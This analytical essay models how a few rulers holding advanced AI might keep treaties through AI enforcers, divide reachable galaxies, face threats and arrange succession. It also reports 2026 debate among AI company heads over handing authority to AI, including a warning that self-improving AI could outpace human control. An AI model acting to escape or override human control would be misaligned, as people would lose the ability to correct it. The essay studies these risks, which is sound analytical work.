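The rulers with 3, 4 and 5 units leave one another alone only because ruler 4 cannot credibly promise to spare ruler 3. The calculation below uses the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, changed only so that ruler 4 can bind himself.

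| Ruler | Share if no promise binds | Share if 3 and 4 can bind themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/12 (25%) | 3/7 (43%) |
| 4 | 4/12 (33%) | 4/7 (57%) |
| 5 | 5/12 (42%) | Nothing |

Both plotters gain at once, and neither has to fear the other afterwards. Ruler 5 might offer ruler 3 better terms, such as a binding promise of half, and ruler 4 might then outbid ruler 5. But the bidding ends as soon as any two rulers sign an irrevocable promise, so every ruler would have reason to sign quickly with whoever was available.

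Treaty-following machines may be especially suited to such a plot, because two rulers could put a private treaty into their own robots without pooling any weapons or telling the third. Trust is also likely to be uneven. Leskelä expects some AI systems to verify each other much more easily than they verify others, for example because they have a similar design or a shared history. If the systems of rulers 3 and 4 descended from the same model and those of ruler 5 did not, rulers 3 and 4 could check each other's promises long before all three could.

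All three rulers would have reason to ban private treaties if they acted before anyone knew which pair would form. Suppose that each of the three possible pairs is equally likely, that the winners divide the spoils by strength, and that a seizure destroys a tenth of the whole. Ruler 3 could then expect about 24%, ruler 4 about 30% and ruler 5 about 35%. Each does better under an agreement that keeps the present shares of 25%, 33% and 42%. Ruler 3 gains only about one percentage point, and if a seizure destroyed nothing, he could expect nearly 27% without the agreement. Once rulers 3 and 4 can see that they are the likely pair, both would refuse the agreement.

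AI enforcement protects the whole group if all the rulers get it at the same time, before any two can be sure of each other, and if the AI systems reject any separate pact to seize a co-ruler's share. The enforcer must also be strong enough, with the victim's help, to defeat the strongest pair. If two rulers can verify each other first, or can amend the rules without the third, the same technology lets them trust each other, which was all they lacked to expel him.

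## Whether rulers who always want more can divide vast resources

Even with an enforcer that could hold rulers to a division of the world's resources, they would first have to agree on one. Whether abundance would make that easier depends on how a ruler's wants grow with his wealth. In a world that AI had made extremely rich, half of everything would be far more than anyone could eat, wear or live in, so risking it for the other half would seem foolish to a ruler who wanted only those things.

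Most everyday wants are saturating, meaning that each addition matters less than the one before. A man with ten palaces gains little from an eleventh. Other wants are non-saturating, or linear, meaning that twice the resources are always twice as good. Someone who wants there to be as many happy people as possible has a linear want, and so does someone who wants as many statues of himself as possible.

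### What the very rich go on wanting

When a person is very rich, his linear wants may be the only ones that affect how he spends his next dollar. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss this argument in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. People meet their most pressing needs first. As they grow richer, an extra dollar does less for those needs, until they would rather spend it on a linear want, something they never tire of.

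Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives a numerical example of how completely spending could shift away from comforts as wealth grows. A person values comforts at the square root of what he spends on them, and simulated copies of himself at 0.025 for every dollar. An extra dollar is worth more to him spent on comforts until he has spent $400 on them, and after that all his money goes to the copies. That $400 is 4% of his money if he has $10,000, but a negligible share if he has $100 trillion. If he cared only a tenth as much about the copies, he would spend $40,000 on comforts, which is still a negligible share of $100 trillion.

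People who always want more need not be generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people who might want ever more years of bliss, or galaxies to own as collector's items. They also doubt that riches make people altruistic. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which at a 5% return would bring in $800 billion a year, and they give away around $50 billion, or about 6% of that income. This is weak evidence about what they ultimately want, because they presumably reinvest most of the rest, and they could be doing so either because they always want more wealth or because they have run out of things to buy.

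At least one very rich man has described his aims as linear. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen offered Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried was willing to play if the second Earth added something people would not have had anyway. Cowen objected that anyone who kept playing would end up with nothing, and Bankman-Fried replied that he might reach "an enormously valuable existence". After ten rounds, the chance of anything being left would be about 0.1%, although the average outcome would be 22% better than not playing. He was talking about the world's welfare, not his own comfort, and an answer to a hypothetical question is only a rough guide to conduct. FTX collapsed in November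 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked Bankman-Fried whether the richest people would in the long run be philanthropists who are indifferent to risk. He thought the idea had some merit, and that people who set out to help the world would be over-represented among the most successful and perhaps also among the least. Risk-taking has the same effect when the gamblers are selfish. If 1,024 people each bet everything, double or nothing, on ten coin tosses in a row, on average one of them ends up with 1,024 times his original fortune and the rest with nothing, while their cautious neighbours keep what they had. The richest person in town is then probably a gambler, though the gamblers are on average no richer than their neighbours. A race for control of AI might select rulers in the same way, and they would then be less cautious than the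 people they ruled.

### How much there is to divide

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how much of space a civilisation starting from Earth could ever affect. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light that leaves Earth today can never reach galaxies now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. That rules out over 95% of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe, but leaves about 20 billion, which together contain at least 10^21 stars. Three rulers who shared these galaxies equally would each have more than six billion.

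These limits assume the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, whatever drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, stays constant. Recent measurements of galaxies by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument fit better with a different history of expansion. Bamonti (2026), in *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?*, argues that these measurements do not establish that dark energy changes, since a modified theory of gravity could produce the same history. If the acceleration did not continue, Ord's limits would need to be recalculated.

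Under the standard cosmological model, each year of delay brings the edge of the reachable universe one light year closer, which removes about one part in 5.5 billion of its volume. A war that wasted 1% of all resources would therefore lose as much as waiting about 55 million years. A patient ruler who values every additional unit of resources equally has a strong reason to avoid a wasteful war and no physical reason to hurry.

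Distance would also make a division hard to police. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) puts the reachable radius at about 16.6 billion light years, close to Ord's figure. It also finds that if settlers spread at about a quarter of the speed of light, half of the volume they finally occupy will be too far away for any message to reach home. At half the speed of light, about 70% will be. Rulers could never check how a rival's settlers behaved there, so before the ships left they would have to agree on the machines each side sent.

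### Splitting everything or fighting for it

Suppose two equally placed rulers can either split everything or fight for it. The winner takes all, but a fight destroys 1% of the whole. The table gives the chance of winning above which a ruler would prefer to fight, depending on how he values a share *x* of the whole. The last column gives the same threshold for a fight that destroys 10%.

| Value of a share *x* | Fight destroys 1% | Fight destroys 10% |
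|---|---|---|
| *x* squared (more than proportional) | 26% | 31% |
| *x* (linear) | 51% | 56% |
| Square root of *x* | 71% | 75% |
| *x* to the power 0.1 (nearly saturated) | 93% | 94% |

A ruler who values resources linearly and thinks he has a 51% chance of winning expects 0.51 × 0.99, or 0.505, from fighting, which is more than the 0.5 he would get from half of everything. A nearly saturated ruler already gets 93% of the possible value from half, so he would fight only if he were almost certain to win.

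Rulers who value every additional unit of resources equally can still reach a settlement, but the range of shares both would accept is narrow. If two such rulers agree that A would win a fight six times in ten, A's share has to be between 59.4% and 60.4%. With the same odds, two rulers whose wants are nearly saturated would both accept any share for A from 0.6% to 99.99%.

Linear rulers therefore have to agree very closely about the odds to avoid war. If each puts his own chance of winning at 51%, whether from optimism or a secret advantage, both prefer to fight. Nearly saturated rulers could each be 90% sure of victory and still choose to split. A deal between linear rulers is also more fragile, since one ruler can demand new terms if his chances rise by just one percentage point.

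This may exaggerate the danger, because the argument about great wealth concerns only the value of one more galaxy. A ruler who fights also risks the comforts he already has, and perhaps his life. Suppose a linear ruler values a safe and pleasant life, which any share could provide, as much as a fifth of all the galaxies. Splitting is then worth 0.7 to him and winning 1.19, so he would need a 59% chance of winning to prefer a fight. If he valued his life as much as all the galaxies together, he would need a 75% chance. If he expected to survive defeat in comfort, he would again need only 51%.

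### Different tastes

Rulers who want different things can each do better than they would with an even split, like Tomasik's ecologists and animal welfarists. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine one group that wants a pleasant, familiar society and another that wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs. If the first takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy within reach, both get nearly all they could hope for, and the second group gives up only about one galaxy in 20 billion.

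Rulers' tastes can differ in other ways too. One may want resources soon while another doesn't mind waiting, or one may want planets like the Earth while another only needs energy. They may also differ over risk. Nobody can be sure in advance that a distant galaxy is uninhabited, and a ruler who disliked that uncertainty could trade far galaxies for a smaller number of near ones.

In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse describes a trade in risk. Annie and Bob will each receive 100 units if future resources turn out to be plentiful and 10 if they don't, and the two cases are equally likely. Annie is indifferent to risk and Bob is cautious, so Bob promises her 30 units in the good case in return for 8 in the bad one. Annie's average rises from 55 units to 66. Bob will have 70 or 18, which he values as much as a guaranteed 35.5, up from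 31.6 before the trade. Both gain, but Bob owns less on average. If cautious people kept making such trades, the people who always want more would end up with most of the resources, as Forethought expects.

Two rulers may also find a way to use the same resources that satisfies them both. One who cares only about bliss and another who cares mainly about wisdom could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise. If a joint project gave each 80% of what he would get from owning everything, a ruler who values resources linearly would prefer to fight only if his chance of winning were above 80%, rather than above 50% as with an even split.

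Moorhouse and MacAskill think joint projects are unlikely to help two linear rulers much. A linear ruler with advanced technology would look for the most efficient way to produce the one thing he wanted, and the resulting arrangement of matter would be nearly ideal for his rival only by coincidence. Similar tastes don't necessarily help. Two people who both value worship but believe in different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because a ceremony that honours only one god can't also honour only the other. Even a perfect joint project would give each ruler at most twice what he would get from half of everything.

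Trade would work best for people with modest wants. Giving a thousand stars to every person now alive would use less than one part in 100 million of Ord's total. A linear ruler would still count that as a loss, and people with nothing to trade would receive the stars only if some ruler cared about them at least a little.

### Goods that everyone wants a little

People who care only a little about something may still all gain by paying for it together. *Moral public goods* (Christiano, 2020) describes a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble has 10,000 times a peasant's income, so a coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to him. But he cares a million times more about himself than about any one peasant, so he values giving a coin away only a hundredth as much as keeping it. If a tax made every noble give a coin, the peasants would get a thousand coins,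 which he would value ten times as much as the coin he lost. Each noble would therefore vote for the tax, even though he would not give alone.

Forethought applies the idea to distant space. In its example, a million people own a galaxy each. Each owner can fill his galaxy with copies of himself, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everybody values. Each owner values a galaxy of his own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations, and he values two galaxies of either kind twice as much as one. If they act separately, they all choose copies. If they all agree to choose civilisations, each gets a million galaxies worth a thousandth as much to him as a galaxy of his copies, so he is a thousand times better off.

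Each party here values his private good a thousand times as much as the shared one, so pooling would benefit them only if there were more than a thousand parties. Five rulers with the same wants would each get from pooling only five thousandths of the value he could get from his own copies, so they would never agree to it. A single ruler would have even less reason to choose the shared good. Five rulers would gain by pooling only if each valued the shared good more than a fifth as much as his private one.

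Such an agreement is easier to keep among a few parties. Each would prefer the others to pay while it kept making copies, so the agreement needs either a government that can tax people or a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. If each party has a 99.9% chance of signing, all of them will sign 99.5% of the time when there are five parties, 37% of the time when there are a thousand, and practically never when there are a million. A handful of rulers could therefore make the bargain easily but would gain little from it, while a million people would gain enormously but would probably need a government to enforce it.

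The result also depends on the wants being linear. If five nobles, instead of a thousand, shared the same total income in Christiano's kingdom, each would be 200 times richer, would value a coin 200 times less, and would start to give without any tax. By this arithmetic, the five would give about 8% of their income if each acted alone, and 45% if they bound one another to give. Outsiders could do quite well under a few rulers whose private wants could be satisfied, but would get nothing if those wants were unlimited.

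People might instead give a fixed fraction of their wealth regardless of how much good it does, which Forethought says fits most present-day giving. The total given would then not depend on the number of rulers. Billionaires now give roughly 6% of their income. Rulers who gave 6% of their wealth would devote more than a billion galaxies to other people's welfare or to other causes they thought deserving.

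Forethought's researchers describe one way that even a single ruler might choose the shared good. He might believe that the universe contains huge numbers of beings who reason as he does, and treat his own choice as evidence of theirs. If he then fills a galaxy with flourishing strangers, he can expect many of those beings to do the same, and he values each of those galaxies a little. This reasoning depends on an unusual decision theory, and the researchers disagree about how large the effect would be.

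### Dividing everything early

Like a ban on private treaties, a division of everything may be easiest to agree on before anyone knows who will be strongest. Moorhouse illustrates this with the United States and China, but co-rulers would face the same choice. Suppose that one of the two powers will eventually be able to seize everything, and each has an even chance of being the one. The winner would hold 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Suppose also that both are cautious enough to value every tenfold increase in their resources equally. Each would then find the gamble only as good as a guaranteed 100 units, or about 1% of the total, so both would prefer any split between 1% and 99%. They would both accept equal shares as long as neither side's chance of winning was above about 92%.

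The gain from a deal shrinks as the odds become more lopsided. At even odds, 200 units would satisfy both sides, leaving a surplus of 9,800 to share. Once one side has a 90% chance, the surplus is about 6,000, and at 99% it is under 900. Nobody knows in advance which way the odds will move, but any movement away from even shrinks the surplus by more than an equal movement towards even would increase it. The expected surplus therefore falls with time, even if one side is already ahead. The stronger side may want to wait, but the weaker side can offer it better terms for signing now and still benefit.

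This argument for settling early assumes that the rulers are cautious. If two rulers value resources linearly, a deal gains them only the 1% that a fight would destroy, whatever their odds of winning, so the gain doesn't shrink while they wait to see who pulls ahead. They may still have a reason to settle early, because they need to agree on the odds to within about a percentage point, and that is probably easier before each has private knowledge of his own progress. This is conjecture, since early estimates might also be so rough that the two never agree.

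Moorhouse and MacAskill add that many people bargaining now could get most of what they want from a modest share of resources, but that the same people might haggle over every galaxy once they were very rich.

The main objection to early deals is that rulers would make nearly irreversible choices before they understood them. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the nation's wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. A ruler who signed away most of the universe because he couldn't think what to do with it might regret the deal too, and he would have no way to earn back what he gave up. The deals would also depend on untested enforcers.

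Moorhouse suggests protections such as capping the fraction of future resources that anyone can sign away, perhaps at 10%, and cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. Rulers could also divide only what they would use in the next twenty years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. But a deal with an end date gives each side a reason to race for the strongest position before the talks reopen, and the deal might collapse.

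Readers of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) proposed going further. Owen Cotton-Barratt asked why the parties should fix the terms when they could agree on general principles and let wiser successors apply them. Another reader preferred a single AI system, built jointly and weighing both sides' values, because two permanent camps in space might threaten or fight each other. Either plan would leave the rulers less to negotiate at the start, but would require them to trust a successor they could no longer overrule.

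Moorhouse compares early deals to a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it, and so have reason to choose rules that are good for everyone. Co-rulers would be unsure only about which of them would win. They would know that they were not among the people without a share, and a division that was fair to every co-ruler could still leave everyone else with nothing.

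They could also postpone the largest question. A century's delay would lose them less than one part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies, so they might divide the solar system first and ban anyone from sending ships beyond the nearest stars until they had thought longer. The ban would be hard to restore once somebody broke it, because nothing sent later could overtake a ship already travelling at close to the speed of light.

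## Whether opposed plans for the future can share one world

A ban on voyages beyond the nearest stars would postpone the question of who gets the galaxies. It would also postpone the harder question of how the galaxies are used, because a ruler may care what his rivals do with theirs as well as how many he has himself.

Princes in the Holy Roman Empire once tried to settle such a quarrel by territory. Under the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, each prince chose the Catholic or the Lutheran faith for his own lands, and subjects who objected could leave. The treaty excluded Calvinists, and many people on both sides still considered heresy in neighboring principalities their concern. Religion was one of several causes of the Thirty Years War, which began in 1618. The Peace of Westphalia ended the war in 1648, recognized the Calvinists, and protected most subjects if their prince changed his faith.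 Tomasik (2013), in *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise*, suggests that religious tolerance was partly a response to the damage done by such wars, and that treaties and new attitudes can strengthen each other.

Co-rulers could settle many of their disagreements by dividing the world. One could keep his part wild while another covered his with cities, as long as neither minded what happened across the border.

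A rule that binds everyone prevents rulers from going their own way on whatever it covers. Some rules only guard against harm that crosses borders, like a ban on engineered plagues, and rulers with very different plans would still want them. Others exist because someone objects to what a neighbour does at home. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill worries that a majority might ban the things a minority values most. He compares this to the laws of most rich countries against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a person who cared only about pleasure might rank among the best goods money can buy. If three rulers decided by majority vote, two could ban what the third values most without any fighting.

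Digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated people who may have experiences, could divide rulers even more sharply. One ruler might run billions of them as servants, and another might regard that as slavery wherever it took place. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that designers could make such minds never complain about their servitude, or even enjoy it, and that the arrangement might still be wrong. The victims of many past injustices could protest, strike and argue their own case, but minds built to be content would not, so only the rulers would be left to argue over how to treat them.

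### Who has the last word

In November 2026, the heads of AI companies argued publicly over whether AI may take final decisions. On the 22nd, after an Anthropic mathematician published work on the Riemann hypothesis done with Claude, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, and he objected to colleagues who treated its arrival as inevitable. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, adds that Wang's boss, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued in August against concentrating power in the name of safety.

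Three days later Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that people should drive much less once the figures show that driverless cars are safer than human drivers, and that if AI can also prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". But Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

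Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he compared the idea to old arguments for autocracy, which he would reject even if an autocrat could decide more efficiently. Society, he wrote, should never "sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". But Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as calling it "clearly desirable in many cases" to let AI finish a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

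Sam Altman of OpenAI had told a conference that month that gradually handing over society's future was a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the same words about letting AI govern. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and of repeating slogans about human control while building the same products as everyone else. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, agreed with Amodei about the slogans. Axios stood by its report.

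Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already called this view the "silent consensus" in an October lecture at Harvard. He said insiders agree that AI will take over, not because they think it good but "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable" (quoted in The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)). He later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball (2026)), presenting it as his own opinion and not necessarily his employer's.

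None of the named executives defended letting machines govern, and the people who, by Mills's account, favour some handover were anonymous. The executives had customers, staff and politicians to think about, and Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only the week before. So their statements are weak evidence of what they would do if they had nobody to please.

Rulers could settle some of this disagreement by each deciding for his own territory. A ruler who likes driverless cars and machine judges can have them without affecting a ruler who doesn't. But machines that command weapons affect the neighbours. Mills reports Amodei's argument from February that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first. By the same reasoning, a ruler who insisted that a person approve every shot might have to drop that requirement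 once his rival's machines fired on their own. Amodei also warned that AI which builds its own successors with too little supervision could improve faster than people can control. The effects of that would not stay within one ruler's borders.

A ruler who thinks no machine should ever have final authority would object to an enforcer AI too, since it would have final authority over the use of force. He might then refuse the one device that could hold his rivals to their promises.

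### When an objection is worth a fight

How much an objection to another ruler's plans hinders a bargain depends on the form of the objection. Suppose two equally strong rulers each value a share of a prize in proportion to its size, and fighting would destroy a tenth of the prize. If neither cares what the other does with its share, they should split the prize, since half is worth 0.5 to each and a fight is worth 0.45 on average.

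Now suppose each ruler dislikes the other's use of resources in proportion to the amount, so that every unit his rival holds lowers his own payoff by 0.3. An even split is then worth 0.5 − 0.15, or 0.35, to each, and a fight 0.315. They should still split, but the range of shares for the first ruler that both would accept narrows from 45–55% to about 47–53%. This kind of dislike rules out a bargain only if a ruler minds a unit in his rival's hands more than he values one in his own. He would then see the destruction of resources in war as a reason to fight.

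Suppose instead that each ruler thinks the other's plans are absolutely forbidden, so he loses 0.3 whether the other holds a thousand galaxies or one moon. A split is then worth only 0.2 to each ruler. A fight gives each an even chance of 0.9 or −0.3, which averages 0.30, and a fair lottery for everything is worth 0.35.

| What each ruler minds | Even split | Fight | Fair draw for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
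| Nothing the rival does | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| The rival's use of resources, at 0.3 a unit | 0.35 | 0.315 | 0.35 |
| The rival's holding anything, at a flat 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Two such rulers do better by fighting than by splitting the prize once the flat loss from a violated prohibition exceeds the fraction of the prize a fight would destroy, here a tenth. One ruler with a strong enough prohibition can prevent a bargain alone. If only A has it, he needs at least 60% of everything to prefer peace, and B won't take less than 45%, so no split satisfies both.

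Rulers who are nearly satisfied are much harder to provoke. If each valued a share *x* at *x* to the power 0.1, half would be worth 0.93, and the flat loss would have to pass about 0.88 before a fight looked better than a split. A ruler is dangerous when he always wants more and there is also something he will not tolerate anywhere.

Both rulers would rather draw lots than fight. But the loser of the draw gets a payoff of −0.3 and could still expect 0.30 from a war, so he will accept the result only if an enforcer or other superior force holds him to it.

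Real prohibitions are often narrower, and then trade may still make a bargain possible. Suppose A loses 0.3 for as long as B keeps conscious digital servants, and the servants are worth 0.1 to B. B could free them in return for 62% of everything, which he would slightly prefer to half of everything plus the servants. A would keep 38% with no objection left, which is better for him than the 0.2 he would get from an even split in which B kept the servants, or the 0.30 he would get from a fight. A would need to verify that the servants were free, and his principles would have to allow him to give up part of his share to free them.

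### Losing for good

In a democracy, a party that loses the argument over the death penalty can try again at the next election. Lock-in, where an outcome is very unlikely to change for a very long time, removes that chance, and this alone can turn a tolerable disagreement into one worth fighting over.

Suppose the two rulers with absolute prohibitions share output worth 1 a year, each year counts 1% less than the one before, and a fight would make each of them lose a year's output but destroy nothing else. An even chance of having his own way everywhere is worth 0.15 a year more to each than living side by side (0.35 against 0.2). If victory settled matters for only four years, the advantage would total about 0.6, less than the 1 that each would lose by fighting. If it settled them permanently, the advantage would total 15. Fighting becomes worthwhile once a victory would last about seven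 years.

Rulers might therefore prefer to leave their hardest questions open. A loser who hopes to win later has less reason to fight now, and a ruler who expects to learn more may not want today's opinions fixed permanently. Moorhouse and MacAskill list early lock-in as one thing that could prevent a very good future, because decision-makers may not yet be able to bring one about, even if they try.

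But a ruler might distrust his own future self. Tomasik sees a tension between being open to new values and keeping one's current goals. An altruist has some reason not to marry someone who spends everything on expensive cars and cruises, because the altruist might come to enjoy them too. Some religious groups discourage close ties with outsiders because members might drift away. A ruler who thinks of his convictions this way would rather win now than leave the outcome to a future self whose values may have changed.

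Leaving the question open also favors one side or the other. While rulers wait to decide whether anyone may create digital minds, either nobody creates them, as the objector wanted, or somebody does, and those minds have whatever claims minds have. A ban is much easier to reverse than the creation of minds, and a patient ruler loses almost nothing by waiting, so a temporary ban is probably the better default. An impatient ruler, or one who expected to die before the ban ended, would disagree.

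### Whether reflection would bring rulers together

Rulers might hope to agree eventually if they waited. AI advisers better at ethics than any philosopher could correct the mistakes of fact and logic that cause a good deal of moral disagreement. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, has been surprised by how many people think that even a single ruler of the world would have quite a good chance of reaching a nearly ideal future. Some of these people doubt that moral truths exist.

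Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so there are moral truths to discover through reflection. Tomasik argues that if everyone were a realist, knew what the others believed and was modest about their own judgement, moral disagreement would in theory disappear. People might still be unsure what was right, but no one would have a moral reason to fight. He admits that realists who were sure they had the truth have often felt entitled to persecute everyone else.

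Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a moral truth would be enough to produce agreement. They expect the correct view to strike most people as very weird. Philosophers also disagree about whether believing that an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive not to do it. If it does, a ruler who suspects that the truth would cost him his pleasures can avoid finding out, much as people avoid lectures on how much they should give to charity. If it doesn't, he can learn the truth and carry on as before. In either case, he would have no supporters to shame him.

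Anti-realists deny that there are objective moral truths, so on their view any agreement has to come from the rulers' own starting points and ways of thinking. Suppose two rulers both became classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. They would still have to agree on which experiences were the happiest and what kind of brain or machine produced them most efficiently, and nothing outside them would decide it. They would also have to choose how to reflect, including how far to trust their first intuitions and how far to let reflection change their current beliefs. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the rulers to two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions, and who are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Advisers trained in different ways could widen the gap between the rulers.

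Tomasik thinks anti-realism could make a ruler more or less willing to compromise. If he believes that his values come only from how his brain happens to be wired, he may see no reason to give way to a rival, or he may sympathize with a rival whose values arose the same way. Tomasik also describes how rivals could agree even if there is no moral truth to find. If two equally strong sides each came to care half about their own cause and half about the other's, they would choose roughly the policies that a good bargain would have given them, and nobody would need to enforce a contract. Each side should welcome this as long as the mixture roughly matches the balance of power.

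Agreement can also come from pressure. After the US government had pressed the Mormon Church hard to give up polygamy, Church president Wilford Woodruff announced a revelation against it in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A weak co-ruler might come to share a strong one's opinions in a similar way.

Reflection would have to bring at least every ruler strong enough to fight to the same view. If each independently had a 70% chance of reaching it, three rulers would all do so about a third of the time, and five about one time in six.

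### Threats against what a rival cares about

Caring about something gives rivals a way to hurt you. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob cares deeply about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Trade would have benefited them both, but the threat leaves Bob worse off than if Alice had never existed, whether he gives in or refuses.

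Suppose Alice threatens Bob with a cruelty that would be as bad for him as losing 0.3, and she would lose 0.01 by carrying it out. If he believes her, he is better off giving up anything less than 0.3 to prevent it. If he refuses, she gains nothing by carrying out the threat, so she would probably back down if she could still change her mind. The threat would be believable if she left it to machines she could not recall.

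Rulers have long won concessions by holding what a rival loves. In 1525 Holy Roman Emperor Charles V captured Francis I of France, and he released him the next year in return for two of Francis's young sons as hostages and a promise to give up Burgundy. Francis broke the promise almost at once, even though Charles held his sons. To get them back in 1530, he had to renounce his claims in Italy and agree to pay two million gold crowns.

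Threats are hard to tell apart from the trades that could keep the peace. If ruler B frees his digital servants in return for a larger share, ruler A can't easily know whether B had wanted servants or had only expected a concession for releasing them. Once such deals were normal, each ruler would have a reason to do whatever his rivals hated most.

Generous rulers would be the most exposed to threats. A ruler who cares about strangers everywhere is an easier target than one who cares only about himself, and he is less likely to make threats in return. He could lose most of what he has by giving in to threats that are never carried out. If even a few rulers carried out their threats, they could do enormous harm. Suppose they spent 1% of all resources on this, and each unit did a hundred times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. The other 99%, even if all of it were spent well, would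 not quite make up for the harm.

Few people have written publicly about the problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who have not looked into it deeply themselves, explain that researchers are reluctant to spread their work because learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) offers one idea. Bob could arrange to care about something harmless, such as the destruction of a worthless token, exactly as much as he cares about the animals. Alice could then threaten the token instead, and if she carried out the threat, no animal would suffer. This helps only if Alice believes that the token matters to him and finds it at least as convenient a target.

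Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that a legal system that reliably prevented extortionate threats would be acceptable to everyone, or would last. The ruler who cared about the fewest things would gain the most from keeping such threats legal, and the others might need his consent to ban them.

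## Succession when rulers may not die and may be copied

Treaties over galaxies, weapons or digital servants would bind particular people, and when one of them dies, somebody has to take over his share. OpenAI's founders raised this problem in 2017, when they asked Musk what would happen to his control after his death. Dictatorships usually face it within a few decades. A ruling group with very advanced medicine might face it much less often, but each death would transfer a large part of the world's force at once.

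### Naming an heir or leaving the place open

In 1952 the political scientist John Herz described the danger of naming an heir, which he called the crown prince problem. An heir takes power when the ruler dies, so he has a motive to hasten the death, and his position brings him allies and money that would help him do it. But if a ruler names nobody, his followers can't count on anyone to keep rewarding them after his death. They start preparing for the struggle over the succession while he is still alive, and some may stage a coup to take power before a rival does.

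Tullock thought hereditary monarchy offered a solution to the succession problem. Under primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, everyone knows who comes next, and the heir is usually young enough to wait for the ruler to die. A brother or a general is nearer the ruler's age and may die first.

Even a patient heir may rebel for fear of being dismissed. *Last step to the throne* (Zhou, 2021) models a ruler who can dismiss his heir at any time and an heir who can gather power and strike. The ruler ignores a weak heir but watches a stronger one closely, so the heir keeps a low profile for a while. If his power nears the limit the ruler will tolerate, he arms himself and attacks before the ruler can dismiss him. The danger fades when the ruler is close to death, because he then has little reign left to protect and wants the regime to survive him. Conflict is therefore most likely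 in the middle years. Heirs have good reason to fear dismissal, since of the 27 Chinese crown princes who lost the title after 221 BC, 21 were executed by the monarch who dismissed them or by his successor.

Saudi Arabia's recent history resembles the model. The throne had long passed between brothers, so heirs were old and already powerful. King Salman dismissed his half-brother Muqrin as crown prince soon after taking the throne in 2015. Two years later he dismissed his nephew Mohammed bin Nayef and gave the title to his 31-year-old son.

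### What succession rules have done

*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. It recorded each state's rule of succession and whether people inside the country had deposed the monarch, including by killing him in a civil war.

| Who inherited | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
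|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Whoever the elite elected | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| The ruler's brothers, by age | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

At any given point in his reign, a monarch under primogeniture had a 75% lower risk of deposition than an elected one. The difference was 63% after Kokkonen and Sundell controlled for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and how long the state had existed. Because perhaps only kings who were already secure could introduce primogeniture, Kokkonen and Sundell also compared different periods within the same state. The risk was still about two-thirds lower under primogeniture, though this comparison relies on the 12 states that changed their succession rule.

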